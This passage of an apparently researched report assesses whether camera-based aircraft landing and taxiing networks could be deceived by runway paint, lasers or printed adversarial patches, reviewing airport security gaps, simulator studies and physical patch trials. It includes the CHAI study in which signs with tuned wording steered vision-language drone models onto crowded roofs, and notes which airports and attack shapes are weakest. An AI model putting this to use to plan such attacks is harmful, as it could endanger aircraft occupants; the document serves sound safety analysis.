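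The case closest to the threat in this dispute happened at a military base. According to Hansard (2025), the official record of the British Parliament, members of the group Palestine Action entered RAF Brize Norton in the early hours of Friday 20 June 2025 and damaged Voyager transport and refuelling aircraft. The UK Defence Journal, which gives the day as Wednesday, reports the group's account that two activists sprayed red paint into the engines. It also reports red paint across the runway.

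The activists avoided immediate arrest, but *Four arrested over pro-Palestine vandalism at UK air base* (Tamsut, 2025) reports four arrests a week later. The group said that its members had "escaped undetected". *Palestine Action 'breaks into RAF Brize Norton and damages aircraft'* (CND Salisbury, 2025) repeats this claim and labels it unverified. In their published statements, ministers don't say when the base noticed the intrusion, but they do say that the armed forces tightened security afterwards. One minister, quoted in the UK Defence Journal, said this included security on "airfield-operating surfaces".

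If the group's account is right, two people put paint on the runway of Britain's largest air base and left before anyone stopped them. This weakens the argument that nobody could paint a runway. Painting a pattern that deceives an aircraft would be harder, because the pattern would have to be large, accurately placed and unnoticed until the aircraft arrived. The group splashed its paint, which takes no accuracy, and announced what it had done the same morning.

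### People with passes

Perimeter counts don't cover employees and contractors, who enter through the gate. GAO uses the term "insider threat" for the danger from rogue aviation workers who use their credentials, access and knowledge of security procedures for personal gain or to cause damage. The TSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) consider it one of aviation security's most pressing concerns. GAO gives the example of a baggage handler in Atlanta who allegedly smuggled guns into the boarding area repeatedly in 2014.

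Airports run background checks on these workers, but outside assessments of airport security are less regular. Between 2009 and 2015, the TSA and the FBI jointly assessed vulnerabilities at 81 of 437 commercial airports, about 19 per cent.

An insider could solve the attacker's access problem almost completely. Maintenance crews have good reasons to be on a runway, sometimes with paint and the equipment to apply it in straight lines. But their work is unusually visible, because the tower has to clear them onto the runway or close it for them, and somebody normally inspects the surface before it reopens. An insider who wanted to cause a crash would also have more direct ways to do it than a pattern that might or might not affect one type of camera system. An adversarial pattern would make most sense for someone who wanted the cause to remain unclear, but the pattern would still be there as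 evidence.

### The land under the approach

A flat pattern about 700 metres before the runway threshold appears several times taller in the camera image than the same pattern on the runway (see the previous section). Whether an attacker could use the land there depends partly on who controls it.

In the United States, the FAA asks airports to keep a runway protection zone clear at each end of a runway, to protect people on the ground if an aircraft comes down short of the runway or overruns it. The zone is a trapezoid that normally starts 200 feet (61 metres) from the threshold and widens with distance. Its length ranges from 1,000 feet for small aircraft landing by sight to 2,500 feet for runways with the lowest visibility limits. The FAA prefers the airport to own the land, but where that isn't practicable it accepts other controls, such as easements that restrict what the owner may do.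 Roads, fields and older buildings remain in many of these zones. Britain's equivalent, the public safety zone, mainly restricts new development and generally leaves the land with its owners.

The longest American zone ends about 820 metres before the threshold, so it would contain the patch described above. The shortest ends at about 370 metres, so at a small airport the patch could lie on land in which the airport has no legal interest. Even inside a zone, the airport has control over what people build but doesn't necessarily guard or fence the land. At runways equipped for poor weather, maintenance staff do visit part of this land because the approach lights stand on it.

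A well-known example of misleading lettering under an approach is "Welcome to Cleveland", which Mark Gubin painted on the roof of his Milwaukee studio in 1978. MEL Magazine places it less than three miles north of the Milwaukee airport's runways, and Atlas Obscura (2021) says passengers see it best when landing from the north on runway 19. The letters are six feet tall, according to The Independent.

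CBS 58's *"Welcome to Cleveland" on Milwaukee rooftop getting attention again* explains that the city council tried to make Gubin remove the sign, then passed a "misleading sign law" to prevent imitations and exempted his. He may keep it as long as it stays visible and freshly painted. Greene, of the American broadcaster NPR, reports that a former council president accused Gubin of causing "outrage and panic", but that the airport has never officially complained. *'Welcome to Cleveland' greeting gag still bringing laugh nearly 50 years later* (Becker, 2026) suggests that the sign was still there after nearly fifty years. In 2021 a man in Sydney painted "Welcome to Perth" on his own roof.

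Lettering on private land can therefore last for decades in full view of arriving aircraft, though other owners in Milwaukee are no longer free to do the same. The sign is weak evidence for an attack on a camera system, because passengers read it through side windows. If it lay directly below the glide path, 4.5 kilometres before the aiming point, the letters would be only about 4 pixels tall in the previous section's example camera just before they left the bottom of the picture. That would happen about a minute before touchdown, when a crew still has time to correct an error. A larger pattern closer to the runway would be a more serious problem, but it would also be closer to land that the airport controls and that its staff and pilots see every day.

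### Lights and drones

Lights have reached aircraft in far more recorded cases than intruders or paint have. Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes in 2025, about 30 a day (FAA, *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row*, 2026), down from 12,840 in 2024 (FAA, *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High*, 2025) and a record 13,304 in 2023 (FAA, *Dangerous Laser Strikes Increase to Highest Numbers*, 2024). These figures cover the whole country and every phase of flight, and they depend on pilots' willingness to report. Even so, they are hundreds of times AP's yearly count of perimeter breaches, and people can point a laser at an aircraft without entering an airport.

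However, these reports show that lasers can reach aircraft, not that an attacker can precisely control what a camera sees. A beam spreads out before it reaches an aircraft, and the FAA warns that it can envelop the entire flight deck. Light that fills a cockpit could also flood a camera lens, probably causing glare across part or all of the picture. Drawing a false runway edge in the right place and keeping it there as the aircraft moves is a different task, and laser-strike counts don't measure whether anyone can do it. The records therefore support a threat of lost guidance much better than a threat of false guidance. The same beam may also dazzle the pilot who has to take over. Pilots reported 328 eye injuries from lasers between 2010 and early 2025, compared with more than 26,000 strikes in 2023 and 2024 alone.

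Drones can also enter the camera's view without anyone crossing a fence. PoliticsHome obtained figures for unidentified drone incursions reported at British airports: 43 in 2023, 70 in 2024 and 83 in 2025 up to 9 October. Some of these reports may be mistaken. An object in the air avoids foreshortening, but a drone near the final approach is itself a collision hazard. Airports often suspend flights when someone reports a drone, which would again leave the attacker without an aircraft to target.

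### How long an alteration could last

Several groups of people regularly look at the runway at an airport with airline service. Part 139 of the American aviation regulations, under which the FAA certifies such airports, requires the operator to inspect the airfield every day, after an accident, and during unusual conditions such as construction. The international standard, which European aerodrome rules follow, requires at least one inspection a day for short runways and two for runways meant for larger aircraft. Inspectors check the pavement, lights and markings and look for debris. Busy airports often inspect more than the minimum.

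An alteration that an inspector would recognise should therefore last a day at most at a certified American airport, and about half a day at a large European one. In daylight it would probably last much less time. At a busy airport a crew lands every few minutes, looking straight at the relevant part of the runway, and can radio the tower about anything odd. In the Denver case, a pilot told the tower about the collision. Darkness makes this check much weaker. Daniel Kwasi Adjekum, an aviation professor whom Sottile interviewed, thought it may have been close to impossible for the crew to see the man before they hit him. But darkness also hides an unlit pattern from a camera system designed for daylight, as Daedalean's was. Paint applied at night would usually have no effect on such a system until morning, when inspectors and the first crews could see it too.

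Automatic debris detection is of limited help. Some large airports scan their runways continuously with radar or cameras, a technology that attracted interest after the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000. The metal strip that burst Concorde's tyre had fallen from another aircraft only about five minutes earlier, too recently for a scheduled inspection to find it. The radar detects objects that stand above the surface, so it might detect a loose sheet or its fastenings but would probably miss paint, which has almost no height. Most airports don't have such equipment, and neither American nor European rules generally require it.

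Subtle changes could last longer, because an inspector used to dark streaks and worn paint might not question a little more of either. Aircraft tyres leave black rubber on the touchdown zone, often over the aiming-point markings, and airports remove it only at intervals. However, the same rubber would gradually cover an attacker's pattern, and a change small enough to pass for wear would also be hard for the camera to resolve from the decision height. A covered or repainted standard marking is large enough for the camera to resolve, but inspectors check the standard markings specifically.

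Finding an alteration is quicker than removing it. Removing paint from a runway may take hours, and the runway has to be closed for the work. In the meantime, the airport can close the runway or warn crews so that they can ignore their camera guidance. The danger therefore ends with the first report, even if the paint is still there. However, an attacker needs to deceive only one landing aircraft, so a few minutes before anyone notices the alteration could be enough if an aircraft with the right system arrived during that time.

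### Small and unattended fields

Almost all of these safeguards are at large airports. The security rules that GAO examined apply to about 440 of the roughly 5,000 US airports open to the public, and they generally don't cover airports without scheduled passenger flights. Many of the airports outside these rules have no control tower, no continuous fence and nobody present overnight. No federal rule requires them to inspect their runways daily unless they hold a Part 139 certificate. The next person to look at the runway may be the next pilot to use it, which could be days later at a quiet airport in winter.

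Camera-based landing systems are particularly attractive at such places. Daedalean's test flights in Florida included one of them, Sebastian, which has no control tower. Light aircraft also approach more slowly and sometimes more steeply, which weakens the protection that geometry gives.

The potential harm is smaller at small airfields, because the aircraft carry few people and an attacker would often have to wait a long time for one with a camera landing system. Most pilots there also fly by sight and would see the real runway. The exception is an aircraft that lands itself because its pilot is incapacitated, when nobody on board may be able to recognise a false runway outline. Such emergencies are rare and unpredictable, so an attacker could hardly plan for one. An alteration left in place for weeks might still affect one by chance, and it is most likely to last that long at a small airfield.

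## Simulator and dataset studies of runway and taxiing networks

Most of the published evidence on how a neural network would respond to an altered runway comes from flight simulators and stored images. Airport records can't show this. The researchers usually wanted to find a network's weaknesses or prove that it had none, and few set out to imitate an attacker. Whether a result is evidence of a threat therefore depends on what the researchers changed, who or what chose the change, and whether a person could cause it at an airport.

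The studies use three designs, sometimes in combination:

- In a stored-image test, researchers alter the pixels of existing pictures and compare the network's outputs before and after. This is a digital attack, and no aircraft moves.
- In a rendered-scene test, they alter the simulated world, for example the time of day or a mark on the pavement, and the simulator draws what the camera would record. This is the closest a computer gets to a physical attack.
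- In a closed-loop test, the network's output steers a simulated aircraft.

A closed-loop test shows whether an error would move the aircraft, but it isn't necessarily the most realistic test, because the researchers may have produced the error in a way that nobody outside the aircraft could.

### Boeing's taxiing network

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for a research programme of DARPA, the American military research agency. A network estimates the cross-track error and heading error from the images of a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

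*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet by falsification, searching for conditions in which the system breaks a stated requirement. The researchers' toolkit, VerifAI, chose the time of day, cloud, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the scene, and TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, TaxiNet had 10 seconds to bring it within 1.5 metres and then had to keep it there. In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent of runs the aircraft left the runway.

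Two of the causes are relevant to an attack. The aircraft veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the test runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts its centreline and edge markings. On clear afternoons, performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in X-Plane. They also reran the failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. Every run met the requirement, so the network was at fault, not the controller.

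An attacker could cover a marking or put a dark shape on the pavement, but can't change the position of the sun. The only part of the study that resembled such an attack was a tyre mark that a custom plug-in drew on the simulated runway. At first, VerifAI could vary the mark's position and appearance, but the researchers found that its effect was negligible and dropped it for simplicity, as they report in a footnote without figures. This is only weak evidence that an attack would fail, because the mark imitated ordinary rubber and nobody had computed its pattern to mislead the network.

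Retraining on more varied images helped a great deal. One new version met the requirement in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent, although it still failed at the intersection. A weakness in an early prototype may therefore not exist in the version that flies.

### Calculated changes to every picture

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, altered the camera images rather than the scene. They simulated a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second, steered by a neural network that received one camera image per second. Software cropped each image and reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the same size as in the GE Aerospace study by Paul and colleagues. In 400 runs without interference, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never much more than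 a metre.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, defined here as being more than 10 metres from the centreline. At each step, a second program calculated the pixel changes that would push the steering as far as possible to one side without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a limit of 0.027 produced no failure, but a limit of 0.028 produced one after 26 steps. At 0.035, the search found a less obvious route to failure, in which the aircraft first turned right and then swung sharply left off the taxiway. Random changes had much less effect. With the same limit, the worst of 5,000 random patterns at each step never took the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline.

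The experiment is a white-box digital attack in a closed loop. It shows that very small changes can steer this network if an attacker calculates them for each picture with full knowledge of the network. Paint couldn't reproduce these changes because it stays the same from one picture to the next.

It does offer two clues about physical changes. The researchers reconstructed full-size pictures corresponding to the altered ones, and in these the taxiway's edge lines had become so dark that they were hard to see. The aircraft also reached the edge only when it crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. *VeriX* (2022), which presents a method for finding the pixels that determine a network's output, reports that another taxiing network relied mainly on the centreline. These results suggest that missing or misplaced lines matter more than fine texture.

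The software shrinks the picture by dividing it into blocks of 256 pixels and replacing each block with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. A white mark that fills one-sixteenth of a block therefore determines the block's value, but a dark mark on plain pavement changes very little until it covers more than fifteen-sixteenths of the block. Tyre marks should thus have little effect on the network, but it should be sensitive to stray white paint and to dark material over an existing line. The network also receives no colour, or any detail smaller than a block, so a colourful printed patch would reach it as a few grey squares. Julian and colleagues left skid marks, puddles and trials on a real aircraft to future work.

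### Later work on taxiing

Many later studies of this task tried to prove mathematically that the aircraft would stay near the centreline. Such proofs need a formula for the camera's output, and none exists for a real camera. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes the usual workaround, which replaces the camera with a small generative network. The network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else that can vary, and produces an 8-by-16 image. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists a taxiing controller of this kind among its test problems, so the task has become a standard exercise. A proof covers only the images this network can generate. If the network was trained on ordinary runways, those images probably do not include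 a planted marking, and the proof gives no protection against one.

*SAVER* (2024) reports a closed-loop test with random noise in every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and 10 degrees off its heading. The researchers could not establish with 90 per cent likelihood that it was within a metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing. A person on the taxiway couldn't produce such noise, though a faulty sensor might.

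In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal calculated the starting positions from which a TaxiNet network would steer the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. They covered runways at five airports, at three times of day, under clear and overcast skies. From one position at Grant County International Airport in the morning, the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and followed it off the runway. At night, the strip was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the same position.

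That strip was an ordinary marking in the rendered scene, not one placed to deceive a network, yet it misled the network badly enough to take the aircraft off the runway. This supports the view that a false line could work against a taxiing aircraft without any computed pattern. It doesn't show how often one would work, because the researchers searched for bad starting positions and simulated an aircraft with one camera and no pilot to brake.

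They also built a second network that detects images likely to lead to a failure and hands control to a backup. In evening light it caught 98 per cent of such images on average across the five airports, and 94.3 per cent of its classifications were correct. At San Francisco, which was not in the training data, it still caught more than 99 per cent, but its accuracy fell to between 82 and 85 per cent, so it must have raised many false alarms. The tests did not include any markings placed to mislead the aircraft.

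Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem studied a different taxiing task in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024). Their network classifies what is near the aircraft as another aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The images came from video of real taxiing, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. A program searched for the worst possible change to these stored images within set limits on noise, brightness or contrast, or proved that no harmful change existed.

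The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This follows partly from the definitions. A brightness change shifts all pixels by the same amount, while noise may shift each one separately, so the noise allowed within a given limit includes every brightness change within that limit and cannot be less harmful. Someone with a strong lamp might imitate a brightness change, but could not change each of the 1,024 pixels separately. The classifier was wrong on about one image in seven even without interference, and Elboher and colleagues say that Airbus will not use these networks in its products as they are.

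### Landing studies

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, simulated a twin-engined Baron landing at Ann Arbor, Michigan. Their system finds the runway with a neural network, compares the picture with stored reference pictures to locate the runway's corners, and calculates the aircraft's position. The tests covered the last 800 metres before the threshold, without wind.

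In one set of runs of this closed-loop test in X-Plane, a search program added errors to the position that the controller received. In another, the aircraft began the approach off its proper path. The researchers did not alter the scene or the image, so the results describe how much error a landing can tolerate, whatever the cause.

The controller tolerated sideways errors of up to 6.5 metres, heading errors of up to 2.5 degrees and height errors of up to 16 per cent. On that approach, the height tolerance is nearly 8 metres when the aircraft is 800 metres from the threshold and about 48 metres up, but only about 1 metre at the threshold. The vision system's errors normally averaged 0.28 metres sideways and 0.69 metres in height, so an attack would have to make the sideways error more than twenty times larger to exceed the tolerance. For the example camera from the section on geometry, this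 means shifting the apparent position of the threshold by about 29 pixels from 800 metres away. At that distance, a flat 10-metre patch at the aiming point covers only about 32 by 2 pixels.

These tolerances are less precise than they look, because the search tried only five samples for each limit and a longer one might have found smaller errors that cause trouble. The requirements are also a poor measure of a safe landing. Under the published formula, an aircraft could cross the threshold 106 metres to either side of the centreline and still meet the sideways position rule. The 6.5-metre figure comes from a different rule, which limits sideways speed to about 1.5 metres per second. If a false marking shifted every estimate by the same few metres, the aircraft could drift slowly towards the runway's edge without breaking either rule.

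Errors could grow in the closed loop. When the aircraft started too far from its path, it sometimes swung so much that the runway left the camera's view, and the vision system then gave no reasonable estimate. A fairly short disturbance from an attack might set off the same sequence, but the study didn't test that.

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on the images themselves, using LARD, the runway dataset by Ducoffe and colleagues. The network estimates six quantities, including the distance to the runway and the aircraft's angles. Li and colleagues trained it on both clean and attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. They used federated learning, in which several participants train a shared network without exchanging their images.

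This test used stored images, and seven standard algorithms chose the pixel changes. The attacks raised the network's average error from 19.5 to 21.4 per cent on synthetic images, and from 26.3 to 29.0 per cent on images from real landings. Both increases are smaller than the difference in error of almost 7 points between clean synthetic and clean real images. Competing networks lost considerably more accuracy under attack. However, the researchers used the same attack algorithm for training and testing, so the result provides little evidence about resistance to an unfamiliar attack. It also provides little evidence about paint on a runway, because these algorithms can alter pixels anywhere in the picture, including the sky.

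LARD 2.0, which Bougacha and colleagues released in March 2026, contains about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 airports, all in good weather. They rendered the same approaches using two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator, and three sources of satellite imagery. They then trained eleven runway detectors of the same design on different combinations of the five sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on everything else. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. None of their tests involves an attack, but this one affects how far anyone can trust the simulator studies.

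All the closed-loop taxiing and landing studies above used X-Plane. If a network trained only on X-Plane has trouble recognising a runway in another program's images, its weaknesses may also be specific to X-Plane. A network trained on real flights might be unaffected by the painted strip at Grant County, or it might fail when it encounters something that X-Plane doesn't draw.

### The missing runway experiment

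None of these studies measures the effect of placing an adversarial patch or a deliberately false marking on a simulated runway, so they provide no patch size, working distance or success rate for such an attack. A little-known or unpublished test may exist, but anyone who claims that simulation proves a patch can misdirect a landing aircraft should be able to cite one. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes a white-box patch attack intended to give an attacker full control of an autonomous multirotor drone, but it does not target a runway detector.

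| Study | What the researchers changed | What chose the change | Closed loop? | Could a person cause it at an airport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Weather, time of day, starting position; at first also a tyre mark | Random sampling and search | Yes | Only the tyre mark, which had negligible effect |
| Julian and colleagues | Every pixel, afresh for each picture | A program that knew the network | Yes | No |
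| *SAVER* | Random noise in every pixel | Chance | Yes | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Time of day, cloud, starting position | Search for failures | Yes | Not the weather, but a similar painted strip, yes |
| Elboher and colleagues | Noise, brightness and contrast | A program that looked for the worst case | No | Brightness, crudely, with a lamp |
| Shoouri and colleagues | Calculated position, starting position | Search program and a grid of starting points | Yes | Not directly |
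| Li and colleagues | Pixels of runway images | Seven attack algorithms | No | No |

The experiment would not be hard to do for taxiing. In 2020, the plug-in drew a tyre mark on X-Plane's runway, and the same method could add a false centreline. For landing, the experiment would need either a simulated camera with a higher resolution than the LARD 2.0 images or an alteration much larger than a 10-metre patch.

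### Misleading signs and landing drones

Misleading signs have changed the landing decisions of simulated drones, but these drones use a very different kind of model, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied such drones in *CHAI*. In an emergency, the drone photographs two rooftops, one empty and one crowded, and the model must choose the safer one. The attacker marks the crowded roof with a sign that presents it as the right place to land.

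A program searched for sign wording and colours that worked across a set of pictures. The attacker knows the instructions that the drone gives the model but not the model's internals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 72.75 per cent of the pictures used to design the sign and on 71.38 per cent of new ones. Without a sign, GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof. The open model InternVL2.5 chose the crowded roof in 52 per cent of new pictures with a sign, compared with 22 per cent without one.

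Both the wording and the colours mattered. Against GPT-4o, attacks using well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, while those using badly chosen words in tuned colours succeeded only 6.3 per cent of the time. These are the rates of wrong choices on still images, not of completed landings. Burbano and colleagues also built a closed-loop version of the task in AirSim, a drone simulator.

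A person could carry out this attack by using a roof they own, or by bringing a display and clearing the message afterwards. This avoids most of the access problems of a runway attack, but the result doesn't carry over to runway detectors.

A vision-language model can treat words in a picture as instructions, but a runway detector, which outputs positions in the image, processes letters only as light and dark shapes. Burbano and colleagues say that attacks that use written instructions are not possible against simpler vision networks.

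The drone is also close to the roof and looks down at it. A 2-metre sign directly below a drone at 30 metres would cover about 237 by 237 pixels in the example camera's image. The same sign lying flat on the runway at the aiming point would cover about 6 by 0.3 pixels from the decision height, which is too small to read.

The drone in the CHAI study has no planned destination, and one wrong answer may be enough to send it to the wrong roof. Daedalean's landing system, by contrast, starts with a selected runway and combines many images. The CHAI result would matter much more for larger aircraft if designers let a language-reading model choose where those aircraft land in an emergency.

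### What the simulated camera leaves out

In a simulator, a pattern can have exactly the colours a program calculated for it. Ink and paint reproduce a smaller range of colours, fade outdoors and cause glare when the sun is low. None of the taxiing studies shows how much these differences matter. In several of them, the networks received only greyscale images, so colour could not affect their outputs.

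Haze removes much of a pattern's contrast on an approach, but less than 1 per cent over the 10 metres in front of a taxiing camera, even when visibility is only 4 kilometres. Leaving haze out therefore makes little difference to a taxiing test, but in a landing test it makes an attack look more effective than it would be in haze. Satellite imagery programs can't add weather, according to Bougacha and colleagues, and flight simulators do so imperfectly. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent.

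Many real cameras adjust exposure automatically, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A bright object may darken the rest of the picture, including the real markings. A simulator that renders every scene at a fixed exposure would miss this effect. The camera may then reduce noise, sharpen edges and compress the picture before the network receives it, which can erase or exaggerate a fine pattern, depending on the camera.

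These omissions probably make finely textured patches look more effective in simulation than they would be at an airport. They matter less for a false line, because haze and processing do not much change a broad white stripe. Simulators also leave out much of the rubber, standing water and patched concrete found on real runways, which may make the networks look more reliable than they are. Measuring how much of a pattern's effect remains after printing, weather and a camera lens requires tests with printed patches and real cameras.

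## Printed patches tested in the real world

Most published trials of printed patches tested them on road signs and cars at distances of up to a few dozen metres, while an aircraft at the 200-foot decision height is more than a kilometre from the aiming point. Dividing a pattern's size by its distance from the camera makes the two cases comparable. For example, a sign 0.76 metres wide seen from 40 feet (12 metres) has an apparent size of 6.2 metres per 100 metres, meaning it looks as large as a 6.2-metre object 100 metres away.

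On this scale, a flat 10-metre square at the aiming point, seen from the decision height, measures 0.86 by 0.045 metres per 100 metres. Multiplying by 35.5 gives the size in pixels for the example camera used earlier. The scale does not account for the lens, and a sharper camera would record more detail at the same apparent size. The scale therefore gives only a rough measure of how far a trial's conditions are from those of an approach, and does not show the exact point at which a pattern stops working.

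### The stop-sign dispute

The early argument about printed patterns concerned stop signs. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed stop signs from a car and calculated changes that made YOLO, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture, miss them. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper. From half a metre, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered prints but only 29 per cent of those with the most effective alteration. From 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference, as YOLO found 28 per cent of the unaltered prints and 27 per cent of the altered ones.

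Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs, though it labelled one a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, because a pattern that might fool the network from one distance would fail from all the others. The same reasoning would apply to an aircraft whose software combines many frames.

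This was a weak test of what a determined attacker could do, because Lu and colleagues calculated each pattern for a single view of the sign. YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so an attack's effect at that distance was hard to measure. However, a coarser pattern, calculated against a different network, became more effective with distance. YOLO detected these prints 70 per cent as often as unaltered ones from half a metre, but only 23 per cent as often from 1.5 metres. Distance removes fine detail first, so a coarse pattern can still work from further away than a fine one.

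### Patterns calculated for many views

An attacker can instead calculate one pattern for many views at once. The general method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2017. A transformation is anything that changes how the pattern looks to the camera, such as distance, angle, brightness or a printing error. A program simulates many of these, measures how badly the network errs under each, and searches for the pattern with the largest average error:

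chosen pattern = the pattern p that maximises the average, over all transformations t, of the network's error on t(p)

"Expectation" is the statistical term for this average. A high average doesn't guarantee success from every view, and the method prepares the pattern only for the changes included in the average.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a refined version that combined simulated changes with real photographs. They attacked two networks that classify road signs, with full knowledge of both. They photographed altered stop signs, each 0.76 metres across, from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). The angles went up to 60 degrees from head-on, but only at 5 feet, and every view beyond 20 feet was head-on.

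One network classified a sign completely covered by a poster as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 views. Black-and-white stickers that looked like abstract art also worked in all 15, and ones that looked like graffiti worked in ten. The five failures were all at 10 feet or closer. The second network classified a sign with art stickers as a speed limit of 80, the intended error, in 12 of the 15 views and as a different wrong sign in one more.

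The group also drove towards the signs at up to 20 miles per hour (9 metres per second), starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and filming with a phone. They tested every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in all of them, and the art stickers succeeded in 84.8 per cent for the first network and 87.5 per cent for the second. At the start of the drive, the sign's width was only 1 per cent of its distance from the phone. A board facing the aircraft would have to be about 12 metres across to look as large from the decision height. The published rates cover the whole drive, so they don't show how well the pattern worked from the greatest distance.

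In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the group's own pictures and videos. Both recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones. They attributed the difference to cropping. A classifier names the object in a picture but doesn't search for it, so somebody first had to cut the sign out of each frame, and software then resized the cut-out to 32 by 32 pixels. A close crop makes a sign at 40 feet look much like one at 5 feet, which removes most of the variation the pattern was supposed to withstand.

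Eykholt and colleagues confirm that they cropped the pictures by hand. When they varied the crop at random, one network gave the wrong answer they wanted about 70 per cent of the time and the other about 60 per cent.

The objection is weaker for some aircraft systems than for road-sign detectors. The second network in Daedalean's landing system also receives a resized crop, centred on the runway. A pattern covering most of the runway would therefore look much the same in the crop throughout the approach, as the stop sign did. A low pixel count alone is no protection either, since the stop-sign poster worked at 32 by 32 pixels. However, that poster covered the entire sign, whereas a 10-metre square on the runway at Melbourne, Florida, would cover at most about four pixels in Daedalean's crop.

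### Detectors and unfamiliar networks

Three of the four researchers who had doubted that physical patterns could fool detectors soon reported that they could. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described physical objects that fooled the same two detectors, although the patterns needed large changes to the sign.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then extended their method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They designed a poster and a pair of stickers to fool YOLO v2, then filmed a stop sign from a starting distance of 30 feet (9 metres) until it left the frame. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, whose internals they hadn't used in the design. The table shows the share of frames in which each network missed the sign.

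| Network and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The attack on YOLO v2 lost some of its effect outdoors, but it still worked in most frames. The attack on Faster R-CNN lost much more. The published results don't include a miss rate for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused all of the misses. This matters most for the lowest figure, 18.9 per cent, which might include many ordinary errors.

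The outdoor results suggest that an attacker limited to a substitute network would lose roughly half of the poster's success rate and more than two-thirds of the stickers'. These ratios come from one pair of networks and a few seconds of video for each condition, so they are only a rough guide.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried to make the detector report signs that weren't there, which is closer to creating a false runway. They put several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard and filmed from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. This attack was more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement than the one that hid a sign. They describe the work as preliminary and had spent much less time on it than on hiding signs.

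In poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, the camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and the attack failed. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attack under such conditions would have to alter these large features, such as the sign's outline. The equivalent features of a runway are its edges, threshold and painted lines. Like the geometry, this favours false markings over detailed patches.

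People can usually see these patterns too. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on Faster R-CNN, acknowledges that a person would probably notice its patterns. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that it would be easier to put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and that self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway because wind also blows them over. Aircraft vision systems must likewise cope with missing runway markings, which rubber, snow and wear can hide. A computed pattern offers an advantage only if it causes an error that covering the markings can't, such as a confident but wrong position estimate.

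### Cars seen from above

The trials closest to aviation filmed cars from a height. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on a version of YOLOv3 trained to find cars in overhead images. The attackers had full knowledge of the model. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

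One design was a printed patch, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. From 40 metres away, the roof patch looked as large as a 3.0 by 2.1 metre patch would from 100 metres. From 60 metres away, it looked as large as a 2.0 by 1.4 metre patch would from 100 metres.

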